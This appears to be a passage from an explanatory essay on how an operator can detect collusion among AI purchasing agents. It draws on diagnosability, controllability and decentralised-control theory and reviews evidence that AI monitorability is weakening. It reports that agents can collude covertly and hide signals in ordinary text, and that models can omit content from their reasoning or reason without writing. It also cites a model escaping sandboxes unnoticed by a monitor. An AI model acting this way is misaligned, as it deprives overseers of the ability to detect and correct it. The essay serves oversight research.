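Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues (1995), in *Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems*, worked out when an observer can eventually be sure that an unseen fault has occurred. They describe a system as a set of states and the events that move it between them. The observer records some events and misses others, including the fault. The fault is diagnosable if, whatever happens after it, the records eventually contain something that no fault-free run could have produced.

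A fault is diagnosable if there is some number n such that, for any run s that ends with the fault and any continuation t of s that is at least n events long, every run with the same records as s followed by t also contains the fault.

The three buyers of copier paper give an example with four states.

| State | Secret agreement? | What happens next | What the operator records | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
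| 1 | No | Each buyer bids €92 | Three bids of €92 | 2 |
| 2 | No | The supplier delivers | A delivery | 1 |
| 3 | Yes | The buyers confirm their limit by private message, then each bids €92 | Three bids of €92 | 4 |
| 4 | Yes | The supplier delivers | A delivery | 3 |

The fault occurs when the buyers agree, which moves the system from state 1 to state 3 without leaving a record. The operator sees the same pattern before and after the agreement, with each round of bids followed by a delivery. The agreement is therefore not diagnosable, even with another year of the same records.

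One extra sensor solves this problem. If the firms log who messages whom, as the operator's plan requires, the operator will see messages sent just before the bids in state 3. Firms without an agreement never send messages then, so the operator will discover the agreement within a week. More detailed delivery records would not help, because deliveries are the same with or without an agreement.

If honest buyers also exchanged messages before bidding, for example to share a lorry, the operator would also need the text of those messages. Even the text may not be enough, because agents can hide a signal in an ordinary-looking remark, as Denamganaï's sellers did with the first letter of a message. The operator would then have to look for effects on the bids or restrict who may contact whom.

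The operator can also tell the two cases apart by intervening. Suppose one of the three firms lets the operator set its agent's bid at €93 for a week. The other two agents will outbid it on its next orders if there is an agreement, and will stay at €92 if there isn't. This works only if the firm doesn't warn the others.

Diagnosability is a strict requirement because the evidence has to appear in every possible continuation. Suppose the colluding buyers have a 10% chance of exchanging messages each week. They could stay silent forever, so their agreement isn't diagnosable, even though the chance of 50 silent weeks in a row is only about 0.5%. Thorsley and Teneketzis's *Diagnosability of Stochastic Discrete-Event Systems* (2005) defines a weaker version that would satisfy most overseers. It requires only that the chance of the fault staying hidden shrinks to zero over time.

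Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2001) give an efficient test in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Testing Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems*. The test looks for a pair of runs, one with the fault and one without, that can produce the same records forever. In the example, the pair starts in states 1 and 3, moves to 2 and 4, and returns to 1 and 3.

The test needs a complete list of states, which nobody has for a language-model agent. Even if each of the marketplace's 200 agents had only two states, there would be about 10^60 combinations. The operator could more realistically apply the test to a small process it designed itself, such as the steps for approving a large order.

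### How few agents might be enough

An overseer might not need to watch or influence every agent, because agents affect one another. Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of Complex Networks*, calculated how few nodes of a network somebody must control directly to move the whole network to any chosen state. In their model, the value of each node changes at a rate that depends on its neighbours:

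rate of change of xᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ + the overseer's push on node i

In the marketplace, xᵢ could be how far agent i's bid is from its usual level, and aᵢⱼ how strongly agent j influences agent i. A network is structurally controllable if the overseer can steer it to any state for almost all strengths of the existing links. To check this, the overseer needs only a map of which agents influence which.

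The calculation selects the largest possible set of links in which no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node. The overseer must directly control every node that no selected link leads to. If there are no such nodes, controlling one node is enough. If 200 agents formed a chain in which each influenced the next, the selection would include all 199 links, and the overseer would need to control only the first agent. If one leader influenced 199 followers, the selection could include only one link, and the overseer would need to control 199 agents.

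Controlling the leader isn't enough to control its followers separately, because they move in fixed proportion. In the basic model, an agent stays where others have pushed it. If the leader pushes follower B twice as hard as follower A, B always moves twice as far, so the overseer can't use the leader to raise A's bid without also moving B's. Liu and colleagues found that gene-regulation networks need direct control of roughly 80% of their nodes, while some social networks need far less. The nodes that needed direct control tended not to be the best connected.

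Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2012) replied in *Nodal Dynamics, Not Degree Distributions, Determine the Structural Controllability of Complex Networks* that real nodes usually have dynamics of their own, such as a tendency to drift back to normal. If A drifts back faster than B, the overseer can push both and wait for them to separate. Once the model includes such differences, a single varying signal can control almost any network, although the overseer may have to feed it into several nodes.

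Cowan and colleagues therefore think it matters more whether a network is *almost* uncontrollable. Suppose A keeps 50% of its departure from its usual bid each week, B keeps 90%, and the leader adds the same push to both. To leave A €1 above its usual bid after two weeks and B exactly at its own, the leader must push by −€2.50 in the first week and +€2.25 in the second. If B keeps 51% instead of 90%, the pushes must be −€100 and +€51. A push of −€100 is possible in the equations but not in a market where a pallet costs €92.

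*Observability of Complex Systems* (Liu, Slotine and Barabási, 2013) asks which nodes in a network need sensors for an observer to infer the state of the rest. If follower A copies the leader, the leader's bids reveal nothing about A. The operator would therefore have to watch every follower, and could infer from their bids what the leader was doing. In general, each group of nodes that influences nothing outside itself needs at least one sensor. In the biochemical networks that Liu and colleagues studied, sensors chosen this way were also sufficient. If all 200 agents influenced one another, even indirectly, the records of a single agent might therefore be enough in theory.

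That conclusion shouldn't reassure the marketplace operator, because these results carry over poorly to language-model agents. To reconstruct the other agents' states, the operator would need exact equations for how each one responds. Those equations would be hard to write, because an agent's state includes pages of text, its responses are partly random, and one changed word can reverse a decision. The links between agents also change when an agent starts helpers or finds a new contact.

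Signals also fade as they pass from agent to agent. If each agent in a chain passes on half of a price change, a €1 change shrinks to about a tenth of a cent after ten steps, too small to appear in a bid rounded to the nearest cent.

In a linear model, halving an intervention halves its effect. The naming games run by Ashery and colleagues had thresholds, so an overseer who extrapolated from the effect of one or two committed agents would probably have predicted the wrong result.

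One part of the theory still holds. If an unlogged agent influences nothing the operator records, no method can recover what the agent is doing.

### Planning for several overseers

So far, one overseer has had all the records. In the marketplace, each firm might instead run its own monitor, which would have to decide whether to hold an order before it could consult the others. Their designer would want the best set of instructions for all the monitors together.

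Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) study such problems in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, using decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes, as Hayler and colleagues did. Bernstein and colleagues prove that, even for two decision-makers and a limited number of steps, no method can find the best joint plan in every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, the worst-case time grows faster than exponentially.

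The number of possible plans gives some idea of the difficulty. Suppose that in each of four rounds, each of two monitors sees either an alarm or no alarm and must then hold or release an order. A monitor's plan must choose between holding and releasing for each of 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 possible histories of observations, so there are 2³⁰, or about 1 billion, plans for each monitor and about 1.2 quintillion pairs of plans. If the monitors shared every observation immediately, they could act as one decision-maker. Researchers believe that problem is easier, though still hard.

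The worst-case result rules out an efficient method that is guaranteed to find the best plan for every problem of this type. Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein (2003) found that guaranteeing a nearly optimal plan is just as hard in the worst case. The marketplace's own problem may still be easier. If each firm's monitor affects only that firm's agents, for example, the problem splits into 20 small ones. Simple rules may also perform well.

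Agents that want to collude without communicating face the same difficulty, so the result doesn't particularly favour them over the overseer.

### Signals that may weaken

An overseer can keep exactly the same logs for years and still learn less from them as the agents change. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from AISI, examined how this could happen. They interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, governments, non-profit organisations and universities, and identified more than 20 ways in which oversight could degrade. These are the main signals at risk:

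| Signal | Why it works now | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Models work through hard problems in readable text | Models that reason internally, or that control what they write |
| Actions | Some harmful actions are plainly incriminating | More capable models, and tasks that people find harder to understand |
| Behaviour in tests | Models have a limited ability to game tests | Models that recognise a test and behave differently |
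| Memory and messages between agents | Agents store and exchange text | Memory in numerical form, or models that keep learning between sessions |
| Internal activations | People can interpret some of a model's internal concepts | Training that changes those concepts or replaces them with unfamiliar ones |

Messages between agents matter most to an overseer of a population. If purchasing agents exchanged long lists of numbers that only their models could interpret, the marketplace operator could store every message but could not read them.

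The likelihoods in *Loss of Oversight* are Taylor and colleagues' own judgements about the period before AI systems fully automate AI research. The experts they interviewed disagreed on important points, including whether models that reason internally will replace those that reason in text, and whether watching and blocking actions would be enough to prevent harm. AISI says in its summary of the findings, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems. Taylor adds, as a personal view, that people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately misbehave, but that bad behaviour is much harder to find when the model itself is unaware of it.

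Stronger evidence came in December 2026. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked several of these properties during AISI's pre-release testing of models and found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published the same day, defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. It cautions that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

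A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), gives some of the December figures. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the previous best model tested. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The test doesn't show how often models do this without being told.

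AISI also asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes (restricted computing environments) while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with under 15% for earlier models. 凤凰网科技 notes that this was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and that the figure excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused. It therefore escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. A newer model, which AISI identified only by a code name, scored 32%, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

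The 45% reflects the model's skill at escaping as well as at evading the monitor, because a model that is better at escaping will have more unnoticed escapes even if the monitor catches the same share of them. The result is still bad news for an overseer that can see only actions, as the marketplace operator does for the 80 agents without logs.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about written reasoning. It measures how well models reason without writing and how well they control what they write. Models that were better at predicting text reasoned better without writing, as did models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models could increase models' control over what they wrote. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, but expects written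 reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more capable.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why this reasoning has been so informative. In the usual design of language models, a long calculation has to pass through written text, which serves as the model's working memory. As models do more computation between written words, more of their reasoning can go unrecorded. The marketplace operator can't recover this unwritten reasoning even in principle, because it can't see inside the firms' models, but a developer that can inspect a model's activations may be able to with better tools.

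### What could preserve the signals

In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers keep the most informative and fragile signals out of training. If a developer penalises a model for mentioning cheating in its reasoning, the model may learn to stop mentioning it. The same risk would arise if the marketplace fined agents for what they wrote and firms used the fines as feedback in training. Fines based on bids or trades wouldn't put that pressure on the agents' reasoning.

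They also want developers to keep reasoning and memory in text where possible, and to keep enough records to reproduce worrying behaviour. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not re-run the main model involved.

Developers should combine methods that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. If a model learns to misrepresent its motives, a monitor that reads its reasoning and an investigator who questions it afterwards may both fail, but a probe of its activations might still work. Simple probes are coming into use in commercial systems, but Taylor and colleagues don't consider more advanced methods of this kind mature enough to replace the signals that may be lost.

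Some measures mainly require more computing power. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. Monitors also did better when they could read a model's answers to follow-up questions, and a weak monitor improved with more computing time. Firms could use the smaller model for high-stakes orders, where the extra computation is easiest to justify.

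Overseers also need warning when a signal is weakening. Redwood Research proposes that AI companies publish independently verified reports on their models' opaque serial depth, roughly how many steps of reasoning a model can do in sequence without producing anything readable. The reports would cover internal prototypes as well as released products. To protect trade secrets, outside evaluators could interview employees instead of inspecting the designs. Employees would also have a way to report false claims.

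The marketplace operator can't decide how developers train their models. It can require agents to exchange messages in readable text, and ask firms to report when they switch to a model that reasons or stores memories in another form.
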